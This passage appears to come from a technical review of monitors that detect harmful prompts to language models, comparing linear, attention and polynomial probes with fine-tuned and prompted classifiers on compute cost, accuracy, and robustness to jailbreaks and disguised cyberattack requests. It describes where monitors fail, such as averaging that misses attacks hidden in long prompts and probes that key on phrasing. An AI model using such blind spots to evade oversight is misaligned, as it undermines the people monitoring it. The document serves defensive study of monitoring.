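Their most flexible version has no such limit, because the probe uses the same kind of attention as a language model, comparing every token with every other. It has about 35 million weights, and the computation it needs per token grows with the length of the text.

### Neural network and polynomial probes

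A neural network probe has a curved boundary. With one middle layer, the score of a token is

sⱼ = v·ReLU(Axⱼ)

The table of weights A turns the activations into a shorter list of numbers, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and v adds up the rest. This model can represent the pattern that logistic regression cannot, in which a text is harmful when exactly one of two activations is 1. The sum ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) equals 1 in the two harmful cases and 0 in the two harmless ones.

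A linear probe gives the same result whether it averages over tokens before or after scoring, but a neural network does not. Suppose a network applies ReLU to the token scores in the earlier example. Each −1 becomes 0, so the harmless tokens no longer cancel out the harmful ones, and the harmful text averages 0.05, while a harmless text averages 0. If the network averages first, the harmful text has an average of −0.94 and the harmless one −1, and ReLU turns both into 0. A curved boundary for each token can therefore partly substitute for a better combining rule, although in a text of 900,000 tokens the average would shrink to about 0.00006.

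Neural networks also take more work to train. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has one best solution, but a network's result depends on its random starting point. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs from 100 starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data.

A polynomial probe gets its curved boundary by multiplying activations together. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe on z, the average of a text's activations, and add terms of higher degree. The difficulty is the number of possible terms. Google's Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 activations per layer, which form about 14 million pairs and 26 billion triples. The researchers therefore restrict each degree to 64 learnt directions:

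s = w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

The degree k runs from 2 to 5 and r runs from 1 to 64. Each uₖᵣ is a list of weights that defines a direction, and λₖᵣ determines how much its term adds or subtracts. For Gemma 3 27B, the directions take about 344,000 weights per degree. In the example with two activations, a single term of degree 2 is enough, because (x₁ − x₂)² equals 1 when exactly one activation is 1 and 0 otherwise.

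Oldfield and colleagues train the monitor one degree at a time. They fit the linear probe, freeze its weights, fit the degree-2 terms to improve on its predictions, freeze those too, and continue up to degree 5. The monitor can then stop after any degree and still work as a classifier. Stopping after the first degree gives exactly the original linear probe, so clear cases need almost no extra computation. When they trained all the degrees together instead, the shortened versions were unreliable.

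The polynomial works on an average over the text's tokens instead of learning how to combine them, so it has the same trouble with short harmful passages as the averaging linear probe. High powers may also make it less predictable on unfamiliar inputs, since doubling u·z multiplies a degree-5 term by 32.

### Monitors built from language models

A builder can get both kinds of flexibility by retraining part of the monitored model. One option is to copy its final layer, replace the part that predicts the next token with a harm score, and train the copy while leaving the original alone. The score is

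s = w·g(x₁, …, xₙ) + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations that enter the final layer, and g is the retrained copy's output at the last token. A language model's layer contains attention, which combines tokens, and a neural network, which transforms each token. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion weights and 32 layers, so one layer has at most about 250 million weights. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work at Anthropic on classifiers made from a model's last few layers.

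An external classifier is a separate language model that reads the text for itself. McKenzie and colleagues build theirs by removing the part of a model that predicts tokens, attaching a linear output and training the whole model on labelled examples:

s = w·h(text) + b

This resembles the formula for a linear probe, but training also changes h, the language model that produces the activations. Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned their main external classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The extra freedom makes the results more sensitive to training settings. When McKenzie and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, changing the number of examples in each update changed its AUROC on one data set from below 0.7 to around 0.9.

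A prompted classifier needs no training, since the builder only describes the task to a language model. To get a probability, McKenzie and colleagues compare how likely the model is to continue with each of two fixed answers:

p = e^(ℓ_high) / (e^(ℓ_high) + e^(ℓ_low))

Here ℓ_high and ℓ_low are the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the answers "high-stakes" and "low-stakes". This method works even when the model would have refused to discuss the text, which happened often. Kramár and colleagues instead read the verdict from the model's written answer, so they have no score on which to set a threshold.

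The wording of the prompt then acts partly like a threshold. Kramár and colleagues wrote eight alternatives to their original prompt. Some lowered one error rate, but none lowered both. McKenzie and colleagues found that small models were especially sensitive to wording. They used labelled examples to choose among four prompts for each model, so even a classifier that needs no training may need labelled data.

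### What the monitors cost to run

Most of these compute requirements follow from the number of weights, because each weight normally requires one multiplication and one addition per token. The table applies this rule to probes on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 activations in each of its 32 layers, and to separate language models of typical sizes.

| Monitor | Curved boundary | Learnt rule for combining tokens | Weights to train | Operations per token |
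|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only classifier | no | no | one per word | about 1 |
| Linear probe, one layer | no | no | 4,096 | 8,000 |
| Attention probe, one layer | no | yes | 8,192 | 16,000 |
| Linear probe, all layers | no | no | 131,000 | 262,000 |
| Neural network probe, two middle layers of 100 units | yes | no | 420,000 | 840,000 |
| Polynomial probe, degree 5 | yes, for the average | no | 1.05 million | 4,000, plus 2.1 million per text |
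| One retrained final layer | yes | yes | up to 250 million | up to 500 million |
| External classifier, 4 billion weights | yes | yes | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| Prompted classifier, 70 billion weights | yes | yes | none | 140 billion |

Cunningham and colleagues make a similar comparison for Gemma 3 27B. They calculate that a linear probe on all its layers needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token, while an external classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. They appear to have the model's dimensions wrong, because McKenzie and colleagues list it as having 62 layers with 5,376 activations each. With those dimensions, the probe needs about 667,000 operations, and the external classifier still needs 12,000 times as many.

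Both calculations leave out the compute a language model uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the square of the text's length. McKenzie and colleagues could ignore it because their texts had at most 4,000 tokens. By their formula for Llama-3.1-8B, it equals all the other compute at about 61,000 tokens, so external classifiers need even more compute on long documents than the table shows. Prompted classifiers that reason before answering need more still, because they also generate the reasoning.

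Probes add this little compute only when a developer monitors its own model on text the model is already processing. A probe's weights apply only to the kind of activations it was trained on, so a developer who switches models generally has to train a new probe but can keep using the same external classifier.

Outside auditors may not be able to use probes. An auditor who can reach a model only through its public interface gets text but no activations, and must use text-only classifiers, either external or prompted, unless the developer grants more access. The auditor could run the same text through an openly available model and train a probe on that model's activations. But this requires a full run of the second model, and the probe would not measure the internal state of the model under audit.

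## How accurate simple and flexible monitors are

Flexible monitors have beaten linear probes in most published comparisons. The gap tends to be small when the test data resemble the training data, but it can be very large when they don't. A better rule for combining tokens often removes much of that larger gap without a curved boundary. Few of these comparisons treated both kinds of monitor equally, so the reported gaps need the same scrutiny as those in the 2019 medical review.

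### When the test data resemble the training data

Oldfield and colleagues' comparison separates the effect of a curved boundary from that of the combining rule, because every probe receives the same average of a text's activations. They used WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless texts that includes many prompts written to get past safety measures. They set aside a fifth of the training set for tuning, which left about 69,000 texts to train on, so the flexible probes weren't short of data. They tested the probes on another 1,700 texts, using activations from 16 layers of four language models.

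On some of these models, the polynomial probe was up to 10% more accurate than the linear probe, and up to 6% more accurate than neural network probes, at classifying particular categories of harmful prompt. These are the largest gains among many comparisons, and the largest gain can be large even when the average is zero. Suppose a category has 100 test prompts and two equally good probes disagree on 15 of them. The difference in their accuracy then has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, and the largest of 50 such differences would typically be close to 9 points. The researchers claim more broadly that polynomial probes match or beat neural network probes of the same size, but that doesn't show how much either improves on a linear probe on average.

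An appendix by Kramár and colleagues gives results that can be averaged. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and tested them on public data sets about truthfulness, ethics and news topics. For each design they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and reported the median AUROC. They took the logistic regression results from earlier work.

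| Data set | Logistic regression | Their own linear probe | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Technology news | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Deontology | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Politics news | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Entertainment news | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Justice | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
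| Commonsense morality | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The attention probe averages 0.976 and logistic regression 0.948. The difference of 0.028 happens to equal the average gap that Silvey and Liu found between XGBoost and logistic regression in medical records. Nearly half of the attention probe's gain comes from the commonsense morality data set, and its average gain on the other eight is below 0.02.

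None of these tasks involves detecting harmful requests, and the earlier work may have prepared its activations differently. The models in the two linear columns have the same form, but one does far worse on the ethics data, so differences in training can matter more than the choice between a linear and a flexible probe.

### Harder tests on Gemini

In their main experiment, Kramár and colleagues tried to detect prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash that asked for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short. Only 41 were attacks that unfolded over several turns of conversation, and none were long documents. They deliberately made every test set differ from the training data in some way. The table shows results for six of the nine test sets. The attention probes here also contain a small neural network, and the researchers selected the "windowed" design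 for further work.

| Monitor | Coding prompts flagged | Long coding prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 75.4% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
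| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long texts too | 0.6% | 1.17% | 4.9% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Windowed attention probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 11.5% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
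| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The averaging linear probe has about two and a half times the weighted error of the windowed attention probe and three times that of prompted Flash. No monitor is best on every measure. Among the monitors with a low overall error, Flash misses the fewest multi-turn attacks, but it also flags almost a fifth of the harmless conversations about security. That last figure is rough because the test set seems to have had only 61 conversations, as all the rates in that column are multiples of 1/61.

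The weighted error reflects a judgement that false alarms on ordinary traffic are especially harmful. According to the paper, the weights are 50 for each of the two false positive rates on ordinary coding prompts, 2 for each of the two on harmless security questions, and 5 for each of the five miss rates. The published errors don't match these weights, but changing the weight of each miss rate to 2 reproduces them to within 0.04 percentage points for all 16 monitors in the full results.

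Using the stated weight of 5 changes the results considerably. The averaging linear probe then has an error of 12.3%, the moving-average linear probe 8.5%, the windowed attention probe 4.2% and Flash 3.1%. This reverses the ranking of the two linear probes, so which of them is better depends on how much a missed attack matters compared with a false alarm. The flexible monitors still have lower errors than both linear probes.

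A monitor that never flagged anything would have an error of 8.8% on the published scale, because it would miss every attack but raise no false alarms. The moving-average linear probe does barely better, at 8.63%. It catches about 98% of the attacks hidden in long prompts, but its false alarms add almost as much error as its catches remove.

### Do the best probes beat language models?

In the main results of Kramár and colleagues, one probe has an error of 2.50%, which is worse than both Flash and Pro and contradicts their claim that it outperforms all the language models. The probe is their windowed attention probe, except that when it runs, each part takes its highest single token score instead of its highest average over a window.

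An appendix gives results with less weight on missed attacks, where the probe's error is 0.95%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. So the claim fails in both sets of results in the February 2026 version of the paper. Two other windowed attention probes do beat all three language models in the appendix, with errors of 0.87% and 0.88%. The paper's more cautious statement that the best probes are comparable to Flash and Pro is a better summary.

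The ranking changes with the weights partly because the researchers could raise a probe's threshold when misses counted for less, but the prompted models had no threshold to adjust. Reading a probability from the prompted models, as McKenzie and colleagues do, would make the comparison fairer.

The difference between Flash and the windowed probe also rests on few cases. Flash flagged 6 of the 812 long harmless prompts, and the probe flagged 10. Those four extra false alarms account for about a third of the 0.6-point difference in weighted error. The paper's error bars don't show whether the difference is real, because those for the probes measure how much results vary with the random starting point, while those for the language models measure uncertainty from the limited number of test cases.

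### How much comes from combining tokens

The two linear probes in the Gemini experiment differ only in how they combine token scores, so comparing them isolates that rule's effect. Replacing the mean with the highest moving average cuts the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%. The linear probe must therefore already have given some tokens in those attacks high scores, but the mean combined them with many lower ones. The same change cuts the share of multi-turn attacks missed from 63.3% to 5.4%.

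The curved boundary and the learnt weights seem to matter more for avoiding false alarms. The moving-average linear probe flags 75% of the harmless security conversations and 13.55% of the long coding prompts. The windowed attention probe flags 11.5% and 1.23% respectively, while catching 97% of the long attacks. Raising the linear probe's threshold would narrow this gap but cause it to miss more attacks.

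Averaging does less damage on short prompts, but the plain attention probe still outperforms the two linear probes there. It flags 0.3% of coding prompts and misses 10% of attacks, while the linear probes flag about 1% and miss 11% to 14%. Some of the advantage of flexible probes therefore doesn't depend on texts being long. This comparison can't separate the effect of the neural network from that of the learnt weights, because the attention probe has both. Testing a neural network probe that takes the mean and a linear probe that averages over ten-token windows would help separate them, but the main results include neither.

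Long attacks account for nearly half the difference in published error between the averaging linear probe and the windowed attention probe. Known jailbreaks account for another third, and the moving average also removes most of the linear probe's misses on these. However, the linear probe raises many more false alarms when it catches these attacks, so we can't conclude that combining tokens explains four fifths of the flexible probe's advantage. The results do show that a linear probe with a poor combining rule is a weak baseline for judging whether monitors need a curved boundary.

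*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study that preceded *Constitutional Classifiers++*, supports this. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained linear probes to detect requests for help with biological weapons and compared them with separate classifiers of several sizes. The probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier, which needed about 0.6% as much computation as the monitored model. A linear probe that used a moving average instead did better than a classifier needing 2%, but worse than one needing 9%.

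Another of their linear probes did about equally well. The researchers added a question at the end of each prompt, asking whether the text contained harmful biological information, and applied the probe to the last token. To continue the text, the language model has to combine the relevant information, so the probe doesn't have to. The probe is still linear but needs more computation, about 3% of the monitored model's by the researchers' illustrative estimate, because the model has to process the added question.

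The mean is sometimes a reasonable choice. McKenzie and colleagues compared six combining rules for detecting high-stakes conversations. On their development data, the attention probe did best, but only slightly better than the mean and the softmax. On the test data, the softmax scored slightly higher than the attention probe. Rules based on a maximum did worse on most data sets, and a probe that looked only at the last token did badly throughout.

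The tasks probably explain the difference. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole of it, and McKenzie and colleagues' texts had at most 4,000 tokens. But when an attacker hides one request in a long document, almost all of the text is irrelevant. A builder can therefore learn something about the right rule from the threat, before training any probes.

There is some evidence that the curved boundary matters too. The attention probe in Kramár and colleagues' appendix scored 0.94 on commonsense morality, while earlier work reached 0.86. They suggest that the small neural network inside their probe may explain the higher score. The gains from Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial probes came from a curved boundary alone.

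### How well the linear probe was trained

Better training might have made the linear probe in the Gemini experiment more accurate. On the public data sets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.95 for the logistic regression from earlier work. They attribute the gap to having tuned their training for probes with at least 10 or 100 times as many parameters. They therefore use the earlier logistic regression to represent linear methods in their charts of the public data, but the main Gemini results still use linear probes from their own training system.

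The linear probe may have been trained too little. The researchers took 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001, and their training method moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Each weight could therefore change by only about 0.1 in total. Whether that is enough depends on the scale of the activations.

The results from different random starts also suggest that the linear probe was not fully trained. The starting point should hardly matter for a fully trained logistic regression, yet the moving-average linear probe had a test error of 8.4% for the median start and 4.7% for the best one. So the starting point still affected the weights when training stopped. A well-trained linear probe might have done better, but these results don't show how much of the gap it would have closed.

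Training each design 100 times and keeping the version with the lowest validation error could also favour flexible probes, whose results tend to vary more. This helped them, but not enough to explain their lead. For the four best designs, the median version had a test error between 2.7% and 3.1%, and the selected version between 2.5% and 2.7%. Selection lowered the averaging linear probe's error from 6.4% to 6.2%. Even without selection, the leading flexible probes had less than half the linear probe's error.

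Selection matters more when comparing probes with language models, where the differences are smaller. If the researchers had trained each probe only once, the gap between the best probes and Flash would typically have been wider. But for each leading design, the version that did best on the test data, out of 100, had an error between 1.7% and 2.2%, about as good as Flash. The researchers did not identify those versions using their validation data, but they suggest that a better mix of validation data might make this possible.

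The designs that AlphaEvolve produced had a further advantage, because the automated search judged candidates partly on long prompts, while most of the other designs were not exposed to long prompts until the final test. Kramár and colleagues doubt that this affected the results much, because the AlphaEvolve design also did well on the public data sets. But the plain attention probe did equally well on those data sets and still failed on long attacks, so good results there don't rule out a benefit from using long prompts in the search.

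Training on long prompts can also replace a specialised design. Adding them to the training set cut the attention probe's error from 3.53% to 2.38%, slightly lower than the error of the windowed probe trained only on short prompts, but training took much more compute.

### Probes against separate classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues offer the most systematic comparison of probes with classifiers of different sizes. They trained every monitor on the same set of about 70,000 prompts written by Claude models. Half the prompts were requests for information about biological weapons. The separate classifiers came from the same family as the monitored model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and needed roughly 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computation as it did.

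About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous questions disguised in various ways, some of which did not occur in the training data. The other 2,500 came from people who had tried to break an earlier set of safeguards and got a harmful answer. Many of the harmless prompts look dangerous, so the false positive rates are probably higher than they would be on normal traffic.

The researchers measured the area under the ROC curve only between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, because the ordinary AUROC depends mostly on rates far too high for practical use. They used a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. If the area is scaled so that a perfect monitor scores 1, random guessing scores about 0.02.

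A monitor made by retraining the last layer of the monitored model did much better than the best linear probes and roughly matched the 25% classifier. The researchers could not publish how much computation the monitors actually use, but their illustrative figure for this one is about 4% of the monitored model's computation.

Retraining more layers beyond the last one brought no clear benefit. With the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers retrained, any improvement was too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs, and all of these versions remained slightly worse than a classifier made by retraining the whole model. Most of the gain over a linear probe therefore came from the first retrained layer, which adds both attention between tokens and a curved decision boundary.

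A builder who looked only at validation loss could easily have missed how well the partly retrained models did on the test. Validation loss is the average penalty for wrong or overconfident probabilities on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The partly retrained models had much higher losses than fully retrained models with the same test performance, and similar losses to small classifiers that did far worse on the test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the partly retrained models generalise better to unfamiliar prompts because they build on a larger model.

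Part of the mismatch may arise because poor calibration raises the loss but does not affect the test measure, which depends only on ranking. Whatever the cause, a builder who chose the monitor with the lowest validation loss could reject one that would do better in use.

The comparison seems reasonably fair, with some reservations. All the monitors had the same training examples, and the researchers averaged results over several orderings of the data. They had chosen the penalty for the probes in an earlier experiment on similar data. They also acknowledge that the small classifiers might improve with much more training, which would make the probes look less accurate for the compute they use.

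### Probes on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues also trained on synthetic data, but they tested on conversations and documents from six other sources, including medical notes, posts about mental health and records of models using software tools. Their probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and had an average AUROC above 0.91, close to that of fine-tuned and prompted language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The larger prompted models did best overall.

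The gap is easier to see at a false positive rate of 1%, where the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model detected 55%. Neither detects enough to be the only safeguard against a serious harm. The researchers suggest using probes as a first filter with a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, where probes detect far more high-stakes cases.

The averages hide large differences between data sets. On a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the probes beat every language model except the versions based on Llama-3.3-70B. On the mental health posts, they lost to almost all the language models, and the researchers don't know why. A comparison on only one of these data sets could therefore have favored either the probes or the language models, depending on which was used.

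Training a monitor on a few examples from the place where it will run can improve it a lot. McKenzie and colleagues took a probe trained on synthetic data and trained it further on examples from the test sources, half of them high-stakes. As few as 32 examples improved it noticeably, and with more it overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which had been the strongest competitor. Even with 256 real examples, a probe trained on both real and synthetic data did better than one trained on the real examples alone.

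This isn't evidence that probes are better than language models when both have real examples, because the researchers did not fine-tune the language models on the same data. They used some labelled examples to choose the prompts, but that gives a model much less opportunity to adapt than fine-tuning would. The result shows that a simple monitor can perform poorly on new data because of its training examples, and that replacing it with a more flexible monitor may not be the easiest fix.

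Much as in the medical experiments, the amount of training data a monitor needs depends on its flexibility. When McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on smaller parts of their synthetic data, the probe that takes the mean did best, and the attention and softmax probes overtook it only with more data. The probes also needed less data than a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters.

The test makes all of these monitors look better than they would in use, partly because it leaves out the harder cases. The researchers had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, then removed texts with scores from 4 to 7 and those with uncertain ratings. This may also hide part of the difference between monitors, because a model that can reason about context might do relatively well on borderline texts. It is equally possible that no monitor would do well on them, since people often disagree about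 the right label.

GPT-4o also supplied the labels for both training and testing. This favours trained monitors, because a probe can score well by learning GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, whereas a prompted model has to use its own. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that people agreed substantially with GPT-4o, sometimes more than they agreed with each other. The labels are therefore not arbitrary, but trained monitors may still have an advantage.

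Half of the cases in each test set were high-stakes, probably a much higher share than in real traffic. With a detection rate of 43% and a false positive rate of 1%, about 98% of flags would be correct on balanced data. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, only about 4% of flags would be correct.

The fine-tuned language models gave quite different results from one training run to the next, and McKenzie and colleagues say one of them may have generalised badly because they had not tuned it enough. They tried to optimise every method but did not search exhaustively, and warn that a wider search could change the ranking.

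### Error rates under attack

An attacker trying to avoid detection is a harder test for a monitor than an ordinary change in the data. Kramár and colleagues used two collections of disguised cyberattack requests, one made with publicly known jailbreaks and the other with new disguises written by a language model. None of the probes was trained on either collection. The table gives the share of attacks that each monitor missed.

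| Monitor | Known jailbreaks missed | New disguises missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Windowed attention probe | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6% | 33.9% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The attention probes catch more of the known jailbreaks than the language models do, but fewer of the new disguises. Good results on public attacks therefore don't guarantee good results on new ones. The moving-average linear probe scores well in both columns, but it flags too many harmless conversations to be used alone at this threshold.

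Even these rates may be optimistic, because the attacks were fixed in advance, while a real attacker can keep changing a request until the monitor misses it. The attackers in Cunningham and colleagues' data had been trying to defeat different classifiers on different Claude models, so they couldn't look for weaknesses in the probes. The researchers warn that probes might hold up worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. Their study didn't test this.

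## Finding out what a monitor has learnt

Two monitors can have the same AUROC for different reasons. One may respond to requests for harmful help, while the other responds to a style of phrasing that happens to distinguish the harmful examples in the test set. The second will fail when attackers change their phrasing, and no one could predict this from its accuracy figures. People might notice the problem in time if they could read what the monitor had learnt. This is the main reason to want readable models, and people often assume that linear probes are readable.

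### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and others who make high-stakes decisions should avoid black boxes, meaning models that are trade secrets or too complicated for anyone to understand. She particularly objects to keeping a black box and building a second, simpler model to explain it.

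A second model built to explain a black box can't be completely faithful to it, because if it were, nobody would need the black box. If the two agree in 90% of cases, a tenth of the second model's explanations are wrong. The second model can also make the same predictions using different variables. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, with a model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased by race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal history instead of race. Both correlate with race, so a model that uses race can imitate COMPAS.

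Rudin also argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Her team could read the models, which helped them find faults in the data, and correcting these faults improved the predictions significantly.

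She has a general reason to expect that an accurate simple model exists. Many different models usually fit a finite data set about equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple enough to read. The 2019 medical review fits this argument, since logistic regression did as well as machine learning in its fair comparisons. But the argument doesn't guarantee that a readable model exists, and finding one can take a great deal of computation.

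Rudin suggests two possible rules that would put the burden on developers. The stronger would ban a black box from some high-stakes uses if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would make developers report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

A common objection to readable models is that people can game them. An attacker who learns that a monitor reacts to certain phrasing, for example, can change the phrasing and keep the harmful request. Rudin answers that a well-designed model rewards only real improvement, as when someone raises a credit score by becoming more creditworthy, but this answer doesn't work for monitors. So although developers have good reason to want a readable monitor, they also have good reason not to publish it.

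Another reply is that an imperfect explanation can still help a developer find a real error, because the developer can test the suspicion on the model itself. Rudin partly concedes this. She describes a neural network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment, and says that even an explanation of a black box would have revealed the problem.

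The most important limit on her argument, which she acknowledges, is that her claim about accuracy mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and previous arrests. She accepts that deep learning has large advantages on images and that interpretability is harder to define for them, although she thinks some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy. This limit matters for monitoring conversations, which are more like images than court records.

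### Whether a linear probe counts as interpretable

Rudin gives no single definition of interpretability, but writes that an interpretable model usually has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or consistent with what is known about the subject. For tables of data, she favours models with few terms because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. One of her examples predicts rearrest from five yes-or-no facts, each of which adds or subtracts one point. A judge can check the sum and see what the model leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge.

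A linear probe falls far short of this because it has thousands of unnamed inputs, and even its individual weights have no fixed meaning. Suppose someone rotates the axes used to describe the activations, so that each new number is a mixture of the old ones. A logistic regression trained on the new numbers, with the usual penalty on squared weights, would give every text the same score as before but have different weights.

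A linear probe's weighted sum is also only the last step of the calculation. Most neural network classifiers end in a weighted sum too, and nobody considers them interpretable for that reason. A linear probe avoids Rudin's complaint about unfaithful explanations, because the weighted activations add up exactly to the score. But if we don't know what the activations represent, the sum doesn't explain why the monitor flagged a text.

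A text-only classifier comes closer to Rudin's standard, since each weight belongs to a word. So for monitors, her weaker proposal would mean reporting a text-only classifier's accuracy next to every probe's. Builders can't read a probe directly, so they have to test it to find out what it has learnt, and this comparison is the easiest place to start.

### What words alone can achieve

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) combined public collections of malicious prompts with collections of harmless ones and trained probes to tell them apart. On held-out prompts from the same collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate. A naive Bayes classifier, which judges a text by how typical its words and short phrases are of each class, was between 84% and 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where the language model has barely begun to process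 the text, were 94% to 98% accurate.

These results show that the test was so easy that it could not distinguish a probe that detects harm from one that detects vocabulary. They don't show which kind the probes were, because two classifiers can be equally accurate for different reasons. The researchers learned more by testing the probes on new collections. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B that had been 99.5% accurate detected only 29% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and 42% in AdvBench.

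A badly placed threshold could explain part of this drop, since Wang and colleagues report accuracy rather than AUROC, but it can't explain all of it. Seven of the probes were trained on a collection called ForbiddenQuestions. Six of these did worse than random flagging, because they flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's malicious prompts than of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions. The probe for Llama-3.1-70B flagged 0.5% of the malicious prompts and 5.4% of the harmless ones. A plausible explanation is that the malicious training examples were questions and the harmless ones were instructions, so the probes learnt to tell questions from instructions.

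It is less clear how badly word-count classifiers do on new data. The 2025 version of the paper tests naive Bayes only on prompts like those it was trained on. Tsatsos, citing a 2026 version, reports that both the probes and the word-count classifiers failed on new data.

### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

A contrast set is a group of harmless test cases that share surface features with the harmful examples. Wang and colleagues made one by having GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in malicious prompts but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded a selection of these so that they no longer followed the original phrasing, the probes flagged at most 17%. The scores must therefore have depended heavily on phrasing, and the probes' near-perfect accuracy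 on the original prompts had hidden this.

A more flexible probe did not solve the problem. On one model, the researchers also tried logistic regression and a small neural network, and both still flagged 70% to 77% of the harmless versions. The experiments don't establish the researchers' conclusion that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, because the probes were trained on malicious prompts and ordinary instructions and never had to separate harmful requests from harmless ones with the same phrasing. The information needed to tell them apart does seem to be available, since the language models themselves classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly when asked directly.

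Tsatsos's probes did have to make this distinction. Tsatsos trained them on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts that share alarming words by design. "How can I kill a Python process?" is harmless, while "How can I kill a person?" is not. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each with harmless prompts and their harmful counterparts, and always tested a probe on a group left out of its training.

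On XSTest, the probes beat the best text-only baseline by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. That baseline, which counts sequences of three to five characters, scored 0.728. Tsatsos then tested the probes on OR-Bench, a separate benchmark with 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. Their advantage there was only 0.03 to 0.20.

| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Alarming but harmless prompts flagged |
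|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |
| Best text-only baseline | 0.728 | 0.640 | not reported | not reported |

The last two columns use the probes' default threshold, a predicted probability of 0.5. At that threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions. When Tsatsos used ordinary instructions as the harmless cases instead of the alarming prompts, the AUROC was between 0.944 and 0.998. Someone who tested the probes only on ordinary instructions would therefore have thought them excellent and missed their tendency to mistake alarming language for harm.

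Some of these false alarms may be labelling errors, because OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process. Even so, training on one contrast set didn't prepare the probes for another. XSTest and OR-Bench both consist of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but different people wrote them by different methods. A builder should therefore keep at least one contrast set from another source for testing.

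### Scores for individual tokens

Token scores let a builder highlight the words that contributed most to a flag. They explained why McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe misjudged the text about a "jammer", but the mistake was already clear from the text's label. A high-scoring word also may not have caused the flag, because each token's activations carry information from earlier in the text.

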